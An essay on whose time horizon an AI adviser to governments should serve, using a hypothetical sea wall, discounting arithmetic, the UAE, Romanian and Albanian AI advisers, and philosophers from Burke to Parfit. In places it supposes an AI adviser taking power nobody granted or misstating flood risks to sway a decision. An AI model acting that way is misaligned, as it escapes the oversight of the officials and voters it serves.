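# Whose time horizon should an AI adviser to governments serve?

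## The question, and the AI systems that now advise governments

An AI adviser to a government is an artificial intelligence system that recommends policy to officials, who then decide. Any adviser, human or machine, needs a time horizon, which sets how far ahead to count a policy's effects and how much weight to give them. Human advisers usually don't state theirs.

A hypothetical coastal city could build a sea wall for 100 million, which taxpayers would pay over the next ten years. The wall would make little difference until about 2070. After that, as the sea rises, it would hold back floods that would otherwise wreck the lower half of the city. Most of the people it would protect are not born yet. Most voters oppose it, and their objection has some merit, since they would pay and few of them would benefit. The cabinet asks its AI adviser whether to build the wall. What should the adviser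 recommend?

### Three questions about the wall

People who argue about cases like this tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether only the welfare of citizens now alive counts, or also that of people not yet born. The second is how much weight to give welfare that comes later. The third is whether the voters, the officials they elected, or the AI system should decide.

The answers can vary independently. A citizen who is 20 in 2026 will be 64 in 2070, so a government that cares only about its present citizens still has some reason to look 44 years ahead. A government can also count the unborn as full members of the public and then discount the future so steeply that their interests hardly affect the result. And someone who gives a child of 2100 the same weight as a voter of 2026 may still want the voters to have the last word, just as people who think a referendum went wrong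 often want the government to honour it.

Suppose the adviser recommends against the wall. Its reason might be that people not yet born do not count, that they count but the floods are too distant to outweigh the cost, or that most voters have said no. A minister who finds the first reason repugnant could accept the last, but cannot tell from the recommendation alone which reason led to it.

### How discounting works

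Governments usually handle later costs and benefits with arithmetic. They reduce the value of a future amount by a fixed percentage for every year of delay, and economists call that percentage the social discount rate. At 3% a year, 100 received next year is worth 100 ÷ 1.03 today, or about 97. For 100 received in 50 years, the division repeats 50 times:

100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 23

The 23 is the present value of the future 100. If the wait is a century, the present value is about 5.

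Now suppose the sea wall would prevent 300 million of damage, all from one storm in 2076. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value of that damage is about 68 million. The wall costs 100 million, so it fails the test. At 2%, the present value is about 111 million and the wall passes, which is why economists argue about the rate.

AI planners, programs that choose a series of actions to get the highest total score over time, do the same sum with a different symbol. Their designers set a discount factor, written γ, which is the weight on next year's welfare relative to this year's. For a yearly discount rate r,

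γ = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

so a rate of 3% gives a γ of about 0.971. Welfare t years away gets the weight γ multiplied by itself t times, which for 50 years comes to about 0.23, the same answer as before. A γ of 1 means no discounting at all. Small differences grow large over long periods: with a γ of 0.99, welfare 50 years away keeps a weight of about 0.61.

Treasuries mostly discount money, partly because money grows when invested and because people in future will probably be richer and miss a given sum less. Pure time preference, written δ, is narrower and means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. Since γ applies to welfare directly, a programmer who copies a treasury's 3% into an AI planner makes a person's suffering in 2076 matter less than a quarter as much as the same suffering today, which the treasury may never have intended.

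A horizon can also be a fixed cutoff. If an adviser counts effects for only 30 years, it gives the storm of 2076 no weight, whatever the discount rate.

### Delegates, trustees and systems that act

The argument over who decides is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which the British politician Edmund Burke gave on 3 November 1774. Burke had previously sat in parliament for Wendover, a borough whose voters were tenants of one lord and voted as he wished. When the lord ran short of money and could not nominate Burke again, two merchants nominated him in Bristol after polling had begun. Burke gave the speech after the poll had closed and he had won, which may explain its frankness.

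Burke's fellow member for the city had come out in favour of binding instructions from the electors, and Burke disagreed. He told the electors that a representative owes them close contact and hard work, must give their wishes great weight, and must always put their interest before his own. But he also owes them his own judgment, and a member who gives that up to please them "betrays, instead of serving" them. Burke's main reason was that laws ought to follow from debate, whereas electors who issue binding instructions decide the matter before the debate has begun, perhaps three hundred miles from where it will take place. He added that parliament serves the whole nation, so a member should resist a hasty local wish when it plainly harms everyone else.

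A representative of Burke's kind is a trustee, who acts on their own judgment of the interests of the people represented. A delegate does what those people say they want. (Researchers now run experiments on language models in both roles.)

Neither the delegate nor the trustee role has a fixed time horizon. A delegate recommends the sea wall if voters want it, while a trustee who thinks only of people now living may well recommend against it. When Burke discusses instructions, he widens the member's duty from Bristol to the nation but does not mention people not yet born. They cannot instruct anybody, however, so whoever speaks for them has to be a trustee.

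Burke's point about debate applies fairly well to an AI adviser, since a system with access to the flood models has information that most respondents to a poll lack. The rest of his case applies less well. Burke called himself answerable for any abuse of his trust, and his electors could choose someone else at the next election. Voters can hold the ministers who use an AI adviser to account in this way, but not the adviser itself.

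Voters' power to remove officials is the reason for separating advice from action. An AI adviser only makes recommendations, whereas a system that takes decisions itself acts for the government, and its time horizon becomes the government's. An adviser might recommend a wall that most voters oppose. If the cabinet drops the plan because of their objections, it has deferred to the majority. If it builds the wall anyway, it has overridden the majority, and voters know whom to punish. But if a system signs the building contract on its own authority, voters have no obvious person to remove. A trustee's outlook is therefore easier to accept in an adviser than in a system that acts.

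In practice, advising and deciding may be hard to separate. Ministers with forty items on the agenda and a ready recommendation for each will presumably follow most of them, and many decisions will then depend on a time horizon that nobody examined.

### The UAE's Cabinet advisers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has brought AI further into cabinet work than Romania or Albania, the other two governments to have given an AI system a seat or a title. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies in January 2026. The announcement does not mention a vote for the system. Its tasks are to support decisions, analyse them on the spot, give technical advice and make policy more efficient,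 according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing and editing, traces the system to a trial in the Cabinet and to a Regulatory Intelligence Office that the government set up in April 2025. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's official topic page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, now describes the board memberships in the present tense.

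The Cabinet AI Adviser, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers, followed on 2 September 2026. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with the UAE's "national priorities", and make recommendations from an approved set of inputs and sources. The system then follows up with ministers, around the clock, on how they are implementing decisions. tbreak (2026), a technology site relaying reports from the state news agency WAM, adds that the system links each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on it. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, reports that Sheikh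 Mohammed's stated aim is a more efficient government that makes faster and more accurate decisions.

In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), AI expert Sami Abdelnour suggests how the 32 assistants might divide the work. Some could estimate a policy's cost and its effect on the budget, while others consider growth and jobs, families, or climate targets. On the sea wall, the budget and environmental analyses would probably support opposite decisions, and someone would have to weigh them. Abdelnour leaves that to people, who also check the inputs and are accountable for the final decision. Emirati specialists take much the same view in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026). One of them, Mohammed Al Ketbi, nonetheless expects the next phase of government AI to help carry out decisions as well as help leaders make them.

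There are already signs of that. The September meeting also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with support from the Cabinet AI Adviser and other agentic AI, which can carry out a series of tasks without a new request for each one. According to the official account, the system is meant to provide continuity and speed. The account does not specify which steps the AI performs.

A UAE federal decree-law, which the Emirati press reported on 8 December 2026, lets federal bodies use AI in their statutory functions and in making decisions, but does not let AI systems exercise discretionary powers (Al Amir, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, 2026). The systems may analyse and recommend, but using them does not transfer any authority to them. Human oversight must match the risks of the use and the autonomy of the system. Where a decision has legal consequences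 for someone, officials must tell that person about any substantive part AI played in preparing it, and the person keeps the right to challenge it. Humans must review recommendations as well as decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

Ministers would therefore decide whether to build a sea wall, because taxing people now for the sake of people in 2076 is a highly discretionary choice. But the time horizon is chosen earlier, during the analysis, where the law allows AI. Nobody can assess the wall's economic impact without first choosing which years to count. A wall that is a pure loss over ten years may be well worth its cost over a century.

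The UAE has published no instruction on whose time horizon its AI systems should serve. The announcements of June 2025 and September 2026 contain no number of years, discount rate or rule about people not yet born. Press accounts of the decree-law mention none either, although the Cabinet has yet to issue the general regulations under it. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed spoke of preparing for the coming decades and of a decent life for "the following generations", but he presented this as a goal of the whole government. In April 2026 Dubai Media Office placed the national AI strategy under the UAE Centennial 2071 vision, a long-run plan for the country.

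If officials include that plan among the "national priorities", the adviser has some reason to look 45 years ahead. That would not settle how much weight to give outcomes so far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare in 2071 counts for about a quarter as much as welfare today. If no one tells the adviser which horizon to use, it will most likely pick one up from the material it works with, including past Cabinet decisions.

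The official account describes no way for citizens to give the adviser their views, and the UAE Cabinet does not depend on a popular vote to hold office. If most residents opposed a sea wall, their opposition would reach the adviser only through its approved sources.

### Romania's ION

The purpose of Romania's AI adviser, ION, was to convey public opinion to the government. Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă unveiled it as an "honorary adviser" at a cabinet meeting on 1 March 2023. RFE/RL's *Romania's AI Political Adviser Is Already In Hot Water* (2023) describes it as a full-length mirror with a deep, calm voice. Citizens could send it ideas and complaints through a web portal, social media or in-person events, and it also gathered material from social networks. *Romania Introduces AI Government Adviser Ion* (2023) explains that the software sorted the submissions, summarised the different kinds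 of request and measured how widespread they were. Ciucă said ION captures the "opinions and desires of Romanians" and informs the government of them in real time, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian government to include ION, the first AI honorary advisor* (2023).

Euronews' *Romania's PM has hired the world's first AI government adviser* (2023) opens with ION's synthetic voice announcing at the launch, "My role is now to represent you, like a mirror". This is close to a pure delegate, and perhaps a little less than one, because ION passed wishes on but could not vote or bargain for them. Its time horizon was whatever period Romanians had in mind when they typed. On the sea wall, it would have reported a majority against, along with any concern for grandchildren that people mentioned.

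Critics worried that bots could flood social media and make a topic look popular to ION. Something similar had already happened in Poland, where fake accounts amplified hashtags against Ukraine and gave the impression of massive opposition to refugees. For that reason, the expert Shrishak told Euronews (2023) that ION's output should not feed into future policy and might at most give feedback on policies already in force. Under that limit, ION could not have contributed to a decision about whether to build a wall.

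ION is probably no longer in use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI policies that lists ION as active and non-binding, with a 2023 start date and the company Humans.ai as the responsible organisation. But Ciucă's cabinet left office in June 2023, and apart from that entry there is no public sign that ION is in use in 2026.

### Albania's Diella

Diella has a grander title than the UAE's advisers but, as far as the public record shows, a more modest job. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the national information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. Rama promised that with Diella's help public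 procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, would be "100 percent free of corruption", as quoted by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, a description that software does not easily fit. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* treats the AI minister's appointment as symbolic. The government replied through the minister's avatar, which told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

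The Albanian Government's website says Diella is meant to improve access to public services, fully digitise documents and state processes, and widen the use of AI in critical sectors. This is a milder role than the title of minister implies, since a minister takes decisions for the government. The government reports 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal up to September 2025. These figures describe clerical work on a large scale and are not evidence that Diella awards contracts on its own judgment.

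Diella was still in place in late 2026, after a difficult year. In February Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported that the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for using her face and voice without consent. In August Rama publicly asked the avatar for its opinion of a fellow minister, and it praised her valuable experience. V K (2026) recounts the exchange with some irony in *Ironia e Lutfi Dervishit*. By September investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging by people at the agency that had developed Diella, itself a tool meant to prevent rigged bids, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In a November video message, the "virtual minister" presented a new model of centralised procurement, as 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reports. The government had also planned 83 AI assistants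 for members of parliament by the end of 2026, to record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debate.

The government's description of Diella's mission includes no time horizon. This hardly matters for a system that helps people find documents. It would matter more in procurement, where choosing between the cheapest bridge and one that lasts eighty years also affects people not yet born.

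## The case for serving citizens as they are now

A government gets its authority from the people who live under it. They pay its taxes and obey its laws, and in a democracy they can vote it out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on democracy, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that rulers look after people's interests better when each person has a share of political power, because the rulers then have to respond to what those people think.

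Suppose the cabinet's AI adviser gives people in 2076 more weight than the city's voters would, and recommends the sea wall for that reason. The 100 million would come from taxpayers who said no. No voter chose the adviser or the weight it uses. A programmer or a ministry official picked that weight, or the system learned it from its training data. Seen this way, the adviser has taken a small amount of power that nobody gave it, even if the cause is good.

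Safety is another reason to serve citizens as they are now. Future people may be so numerous that almost any sacrifice by the living looks small beside their interests, and rulers have used grand, distant goals to excuse terrible treatment of their subjects. Voters who can remove a government limit what it can impose on them for such goals. An adviser that counts only what present citizens value keeps to that limit, even when forecasts promise great benefits later.

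One objection is that democracy requires a place for future people. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, describe an influential view that everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect has a right to be included in making it. The flood victims of 2076 would qualify. A narrower rule reserves that right for people whom the law binds, which would exclude future people whom today's climate policies affect but don't legally bind. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, also challenges the idea that a democracy must include future generations to be legitimate. The narrower rule works best for decisions that later people can undo. It suits climate policy less well, because a parliament in 2076 could repeal any law from 2026 but could not undo a flood that the law had contributed to.

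This position gives later people weight to the extent that living citizens care about them, which surveys can measure. If enough residents want their grandchildren to be able to live in the lower city, an adviser that serves those residents will recommend the wall. The unborn count roughly as a historic building does, because somebody alive values them. If voters stop caring about future generations, the adviser has to stop giving them weight.

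### The argument from democracy for discounting

Economists turned this view into a rule for setting the discount rate, though they had earlier believed nearly the opposite. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that people who prefer a pleasure merely because it comes sooner are reasoning badly. He called government "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" and thought it should correct the mistake. According to Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, mainstream economists in Britain and America gave up on measuring well-being objectively in the 1930s and 1940s and took people's preferences as given. The right discount rate for a public project became the rate that most living members of society preferred.

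In 1957 the economist Eckstein presented this as an application of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should guide policy. Marglin (1963) went further and rejected Pigou's view as "authoritarian". Marglin argued that if citizens care less about the distant future, a democratic government must too, because it has no right to replace their time preferences with its own.

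The rule is milder in practice than it sounds. Eckstein and Marglin doubted that markets show what citizens want from their government. Someone may borrow at a high rate to buy a car and still want the city to plan for the next century. They thought people prefer a lower discount rate for public projects than for private purchases, and proposed estimating that rate from both market prices and political processes. Other economists criticized the distinction, and some relied on market data alone.

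This disagreement could decide whether the city builds its wall, which fails the test at a discount rate of 3% and passes at 2%. If residents' market choices imply a rate of 3% but they want their government to use 2%, two advisers could both serve present citizens faithfully and still make opposite recommendations.

The quarrel returned with the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, which used a low discount rate and acknowledged that its economics rested on ethical assumptions. The American economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman objected. According to *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025), they insisted that values should come from the public's preferences, as markets reveal them, and not from ethics. Broome, a philosopher, thinks they were wrong to see economics as independent of ethics. That seems right, because the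 decision to rely on preferences is itself an ethical one. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) argues that market rates have limited moral authority, but that it is also dangerous to rely on rates "chosen by elites or philosopher kings". The second concern applies fairly well to an AI adviser whose designers built in a discount rate.

It is also hard to say who the present citizens are. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so a government that applies pure time preference disadvantages its younger citizens as well as the unborn. Take two voters born 25 years apart. With a δ of 3%, a good year at age 70 counts about 2.1 times as much for the older voter as for the younger one (1.03²⁵ ≈ 2.1). An adviser that gives equal weight to every living citizen's whole life therefore can't use that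 δ, even if most citizens favour it. Marglin's rule would require the adviser to follow their preference, though the young could at least vote against it.

### Parfit's reply, and whether it reaches an adviser

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, answers the argument from democracy by separating two questions. The first is whether a community is morally justified in caring less about the remote effects of its policies. The second is whether the government should override the community if most of its members think caring less is justified. A belief in democracy is relevant only to the second question. It could show that the majority is right to care less only if whatever a majority wants must be right, and few democrats believe that. In Parfit's example, if a majority wanted an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, its votes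 would not show that it was right not to care.

The American philosopher John Rawls held a similar view in a passage that Robinson quotes. Rawls saw "nothing sacrosanct" in the public's decision about how much to save for later generations, and thought it was more open to question because those generations are absent. In his view, people can condemn such a decision, and even refuse to comply with it, and still be democrats, as long as they don't want to replace democracy with something else.

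At first sight this reply suits an adviser better than anyone, because an adviser has no power to override a majority. If the cabinet asks whether to build the wall, the adviser can say that it should and that the voters are mistaken, and the voters lose nothing. Broome sees human experts in much this way. In a passage from *Climate Matters* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The new John Broome book* (2012), Broome writes that experts in a democracy offer views, with arguments and evidence, to help people and their representatives form judgments. Economists, by contrast, typically think their role is to make the public's existing preferences prevail.

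But Broome has in mind an expert who takes part in public deliberation, where people can argue back. The UAE's Cabinet AI Adviser reportedly gives ministers a final recommendation on each topic. If a system like that used a δ of zero, a minister reading "build the wall" would have no way to tell. The system would be giving ministers a judgment rather than helping them form one. Parfit's distinction also requires someone to take up the question of overriding after the adviser has said what would be right, and nobody does this if ministers approve nearly everything on a long agenda with little scrutiny.

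The reply therefore defends an adviser that shows its reasons, reports what the majority wants and says clearly where it disagrees. It does little to defend a system that acts for the government. Parfit set aside the question of whether a government should override the majority as irrelevant to the moral question. A system that signs contracts cannot set it aside, so the argument from democracy applies fully to such a system.

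Parfit also concedes that common-sense morality lets people give some priority to those with whom they have a special relationship, and the examples include a representative and "those whom he represents". But this priority doesn't cover grave harms. If a government expects fallout from its nuclear tests to kill several people, it does no better by moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead, and Parfit thinks the same may hold for harms to remote descendants. In the sea wall case, the city can probably give present citizens some priority, since it would be failing to prevent a flood that it did not cause. Burying leaky radioactive waste under the lower city would be different, because the city would be causing the harm.

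### Nobody can be appointed by the unborn

An adviser that gives future people weight of their own, beyond what citizens give them, is in some sense claiming to speak for them. Future people cannot appoint or instruct it, which is the authorisation problem, and they cannot dismiss it, so it is not accountable to them. In ordinary politics, as Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain, we attribute a representative's acts to the people represented, and say that the American people made a law through Congress. We cannot attribute the adviser's recommendations to future people in that sense.

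The gap would matter less if future people's interests were easy to foresee. Some are, such as the need for food and dry land. But the further ahead we look, the less we know, and people in 2076 will disagree with one another and with the people of 2176. The philosopher Anja Karnein concludes that representatives whom nobody can contradict may use the unborn to advance an agenda of their own, a concern Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey take seriously. An AI adviser's agenda might come from the company that trained it or the ministry that bought it.

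Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think someone can become a representative without an election if a relevant audience, such as a court, recognises them as one. The Philippine Supreme Court did this when it let children sue over logging on behalf of later generations. A cabinet could recognise an AI adviser in the same way, but the living would then be choosing who speaks for the unborn, and might choose a representative who suits them. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey therefore favour limits on whom an audience may recognise. The courts they discuss checked whether what the plaintiffs wanted or had publicly stood for matched the interests of future people.

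Another possibility is surrogate representation, in which a representative speaks for people outside their own electorate because of shared characteristics or commitments. A gay legislator, for example, may represent gay people across the country. Some theorists would have young members of parliament represent the unborn on this basis. But the gap between a member aged 25 and one aged 65 hardly matters over two centuries, and the evidence is mixed on whether the young discount the future less than the old. An AI adviser has no age or life history in common with anyone, so it could qualify as a surrogate only through its commitments, which its designers choose.

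The third form, indicative representation, comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Under it, an independent expert with a clear brief acts as the represented would act in comparable conditions. This form fits an AI adviser best, because officials can give the adviser a narrow brief and test it on thousands of cases before they use it. But two of Pettit's conditions are hard to meet. The represented should broadly accept the criteria in the brief, which the unborn cannot do, and the representative should be independent of elected politicians. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey worry that governments can underfund or abolish a future-generations office. Governments can also retrain an AI adviser, and the public might never notice.

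In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy judges that none of these difficulties is intractable but that some are serious. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, doubts that authorisation is necessary, since some claims to represent people can be democratically legitimate without it. If so, the authorisation problem doesn't rule out speaking for the unborn, though it is still a good reason to distrust anyone who volunteers to do so.

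Byskov and Hyams argue in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* that communities already harmed by climate change should speak for future generations. They ask whom future generations would approve if they could, much as a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient has to ask what the patient would have wanted. They argue that future generations would want somebody who is motivated to act for them and who knows from experience what it is like to live with the damage, because scientific data can't convey that. Motivation is easy to fake, so Byskov and Hyams look for people with similar experience, which often produces empathy and makes people want to help. In the coastal city, families whose homes have flooded would speak for the people of 2076.

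Byskov and Hyams don't want these representatives to dictate policy. Present people would have their own representatives, and institutions would make the two groups compromise. They also consider the objection that harmed communities might prefer quick relief, perhaps paid for with debt that later generations must repay. They reply that the interests of these communities and later generations often coincide, and that empathy would restrain the representatives. These interests do often coincide, but a family whose kitchen is flooded has good reason to want pumps this year ahead of a wall that matters in 2076, and empathy for living victims may not extend to people living fifty years from now.

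An AI adviser fails this test because it has never lived through a flood. It could at most pass on the testimony of people who have. The proposal is also limited to climate planning. For many long-term problems, such as a public debt due in 2090, there may be no community that has already suffered the harm.

### Aligning an AI system with the people it affects

AI researchers face the same issue when they choose an alignment target, meaning the futures a system should try to bring about. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes the "will of humanity" as the target for systems that affect everybody. For a system with a smaller reach, such as a local government, it proposes the will of the people the system affects.

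Konya and colleagues treat the current will of humanity as the will of all humans now alive, and add people as they are born. A flood victim of 2076 who is born in 2060 is therefore not counted until 2060, more than thirty years after the city has decided about the wall.

They represent this will as a large table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a wish or a statement of values. The entry wᵢⱼ records how well item j fits the will of person i. If mⱼₖ is how well item j matches a possible future k, then the fit between that future and the person is

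Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼₖ

that is, the products added up over all the items. Say a resident's entries are 0.6 for "my taxes stay low" and 0.8 for "my grandchildren can live here". A future with the wall matches the first at −1 and the second at +1, so it scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. A future without the wall scores −0.2. The system would conclude that the resident favours the wall, even if she told a pollster the opposite.

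Turning many such rows into one decision requires a rule for combining them, and Konya and colleagues don't commit to one. Two rules can both serve citizens as they are now and still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the city has 500,000 taxpayers, so the wall costs each of them 200. If 60% would pay nothing for it and 40% would pay 600, a majority vote would reject the wall. Adding up what people would pay favours building it, because the total is 120 million and the wall costs 100 million.

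Collecting the entries is hard too. Konya and colleagues want them to come from deliberate, voluntary acts, such as voting, by people who understand how those acts affect the future. Romania's ION, which gathered material from social networks, would often have failed that standard. Konya and colleagues calculate that if every human contributed one item, then spent a year rating items nonstop at ten seconds each, they would fill 0.04% of the table. The coastal city's taxpayers would need about 58 days without sleep to fill theirs. A real system would have to guess most of the entries.

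It would also have to decide which entries to trust. Konya and colleagues suggest giving priority to the well-informed part of people's will, meaning what people would still want if they understood reality perfectly. If residents oppose the wall only because they think the sea has stopped rising, their opposition would count for less. This is sensible, but the system would then be using its own view of the facts to help decide what counts as the citizens' will, which moves it from the role of delegate toward that of trustee.

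Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences as a target. They argue that people's values, even when coherent and locally legitimate, often drive societies into dysfunction. They would train AI systems to be competent within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let systems adapt to local values only after meeting those requirements. They answer the complaint that this is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms and that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. Parfit made essentially the same distinction between legitimate processes and good results.

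Their evidence is uneven. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and still detest it. Present bias is more relevant to the wall. People often choose immediate rewards over what they want on reflection, and a system trained on approval will learn to go along with the impulse. Correcting for this would lengthen an adviser's time horizon, but only as far as citizens themselves want on reflection.

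On the wall, Kazeev and Phan are closer to Konya and colleagues than their thesis suggests. Their floor requires the adviser to assess the flood risk accurately and report it even when voters hate the answer. But they treat growth versus conservation as a legitimate tradeoff, on which an AI system should adapt to the population it serves, and paying now to prevent a flood in 2076 looks like the same kind of choice. Their honesty rule forbids an adviser to play down the flood to please voters, or to exaggerate it to get the wall built for the sake of the unborn.

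## The case for counting all generations equally

Those who count all generations equally hold that the suffering of a flood victim in 2076 matters in its own right, and that its date makes it no better or worse. An adviser that serves citizens as they are now would instead give that suffering whatever weight living voters choose. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) reached the equal-weight view while asking whose happiness a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, should count. He wrote that when someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness" from a universal point of view. Later people should therefore concern a utilitarian as much as the living do, except that our effects on them, and even their existence, are less certain.

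In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the practice on weak imagination. Parfit defended the same conclusion by comparing time with space. The people to whom we owe most tend to live near us, so distance in space roughly correlates with obligation, as distance in time does. Yet nobody proposes to discount a policy's effects by some percentage per yard.

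This argument is not a proof. Parfit looked for a reason why lateness alone should matter and found only other factors that tend to accompany it. The American economist Kenneth Arrow presented the argument as extending ordinary equality to future people, and saw it reflected in rules on nuclear waste. Some of these rules require a very low chance of a leak over the next ten thousand years, which makes sense only with almost no discounting. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, harm ten thousand years away would count for about 1/10⁴³ as much as the same harm today. Public dread of radiation may explain these rules just as well as any principle does, but they show that governments can plan this way.

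### Which reasons for discounting survive

Parfit's advice is to count each real reason for discounting separately and drop the general rate. The general rate can go badly wrong. At 5% a year, one death next year outweighs nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit put the figure at over a billion, which is too high, but the smaller number makes the point.)

The risk of extinction is a real reason, because a flood can't hurt people who never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of surviving a century is

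0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so welfare in 2126 keeps about 90% of its weight. An AI planner could express this with a γ of 0.999 and still have a δ of zero. The result depends heavily on the estimate, since a yearly risk of 1% would leave only a 37% chance. But two people who disagree about that number disagree about the facts, and neither need think that later suffering matters less.

Other uncertainty does not grow at a steady yearly rate, and some predictions become more likely to come true over a longer period. For example, the sea is more likely to have overtopped the city's present defences by 2100 than by 2040.

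Differences in wealth can also justify discounting, even if all generations count equally. Suppose the residents of 2076 are twice as rich as today's taxpayers, and that a given sum is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The 300 million of storm damage then counts as 150 million, or about 143 million after allowing for extinction. The wall costs 100 million, so it is still worth building. If floods have left the lower city's residents poorer than today's taxpayers by then, the adjustment increases the weight given to the damage.

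Investment returns are a trickier case. If the city invested the 100 million at 3% a year, it would have about 438 million by 2076, more than enough to pay for the damage. That is a good argument against the wall if the city will actually invest the money and give it to the victims, but Parfit argues that it fails if nobody intends to pay them. Taxpayers who vote down the wall will presumably keep their money, and no fund could compensate people who drown.

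After these adjustments, mere lateness has no work left to do.

### Institutional longtermism

The philosophers Jacob Barrett and Andreas Schmidt turn equal concern for later people into a standard for states. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) defines institutional longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in the strong version the top priority, when people build or shape institutions. A later version of the essay, *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), has a softer definition, on which we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects.

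This requires more than impartiality. It also requires that there may be very many future people and that present choices can predictably help them. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, about 10,000 for everyone now alive, but advise treating such numbers very cautiously. Whether forecasts extend far enough ahead to guide decisions is a separate problem.

Longtermists also disagree about how far ahead to look. Some think extinction is likely enough that only the next few thousand years matter much, while others look ahead millions of years. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1%, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. The longer view therefore depends on the controversial assumption that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present dangerous period. Schmidt and Barrett find the shorter view easier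 to defend, and a few thousand years is more than long enough for planning a sea wall.

States in particular should take this on because they have large budgets and legal powers, and their institutions tend to last. They also avoid a problem that individual donors face. Suppose someone can either save 100 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves 1,000 lives on average, but choosing it looks fanatical. A donor hoping to influence the distant future may face odds like these, but a state usually has a much better chance of making a difference. For example, a city that builds a flood wall can be fairly confident of keeping water out.

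### Legitimacy, freedom and democracy

Legitimacy, a government's right to rule, is the hardest of these values for longtermists. On common theories, it comes from the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. An unpopular policy for the distant future may have none of these. Schmidt and Barrett are sceptical of the suggestion that a long-term threat such as climate change is an emergency, and that emergencies expand what a government may legitimately do. Many theorists think a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can acquire legitimacy by doing enough good. A government in permanent emergency should also alarm longtermists, because it could entrench itself and its mistakes for a very long time.

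Schmidt and Barrett also discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that people may one day be able to make weapons of mass destruction in a garage, and that only mass surveillance could stop them. They reply that later people's freedom counts too, so a longtermist has reason to protect free institutions. Free societies are also less likely to fix one contested set of values in place. This argument works well if freedom is a good that governments should promote, but less well if each person has a right to freedom that the state may not trade away. Schmidt and Barrett accept that such rights might limit what longtermists can do.

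Democracy has a mixed record on long-term problems. Elections reward politicians for short-term results, and the unborn can't vote. But authoritarian governments have done poorly on the environment, and the only systematic attempt Schmidt and Barrett know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This correlation can't show that democracy causes the better performance, since many democracies are also rich, but it makes it hard to argue that concern for the future requires less democracy.

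### Future people in AI alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks whether an AI system aligned with people's interests should count only those now alive. Gabriel notes that a system serving the living will show some concern for future people, because the living care about them. That concern probably weakens for people further in the future. Gabriel therefore thinks it better to base concern for future people on the idea that they have value themselves and deserve consideration when people design powerful technologies.

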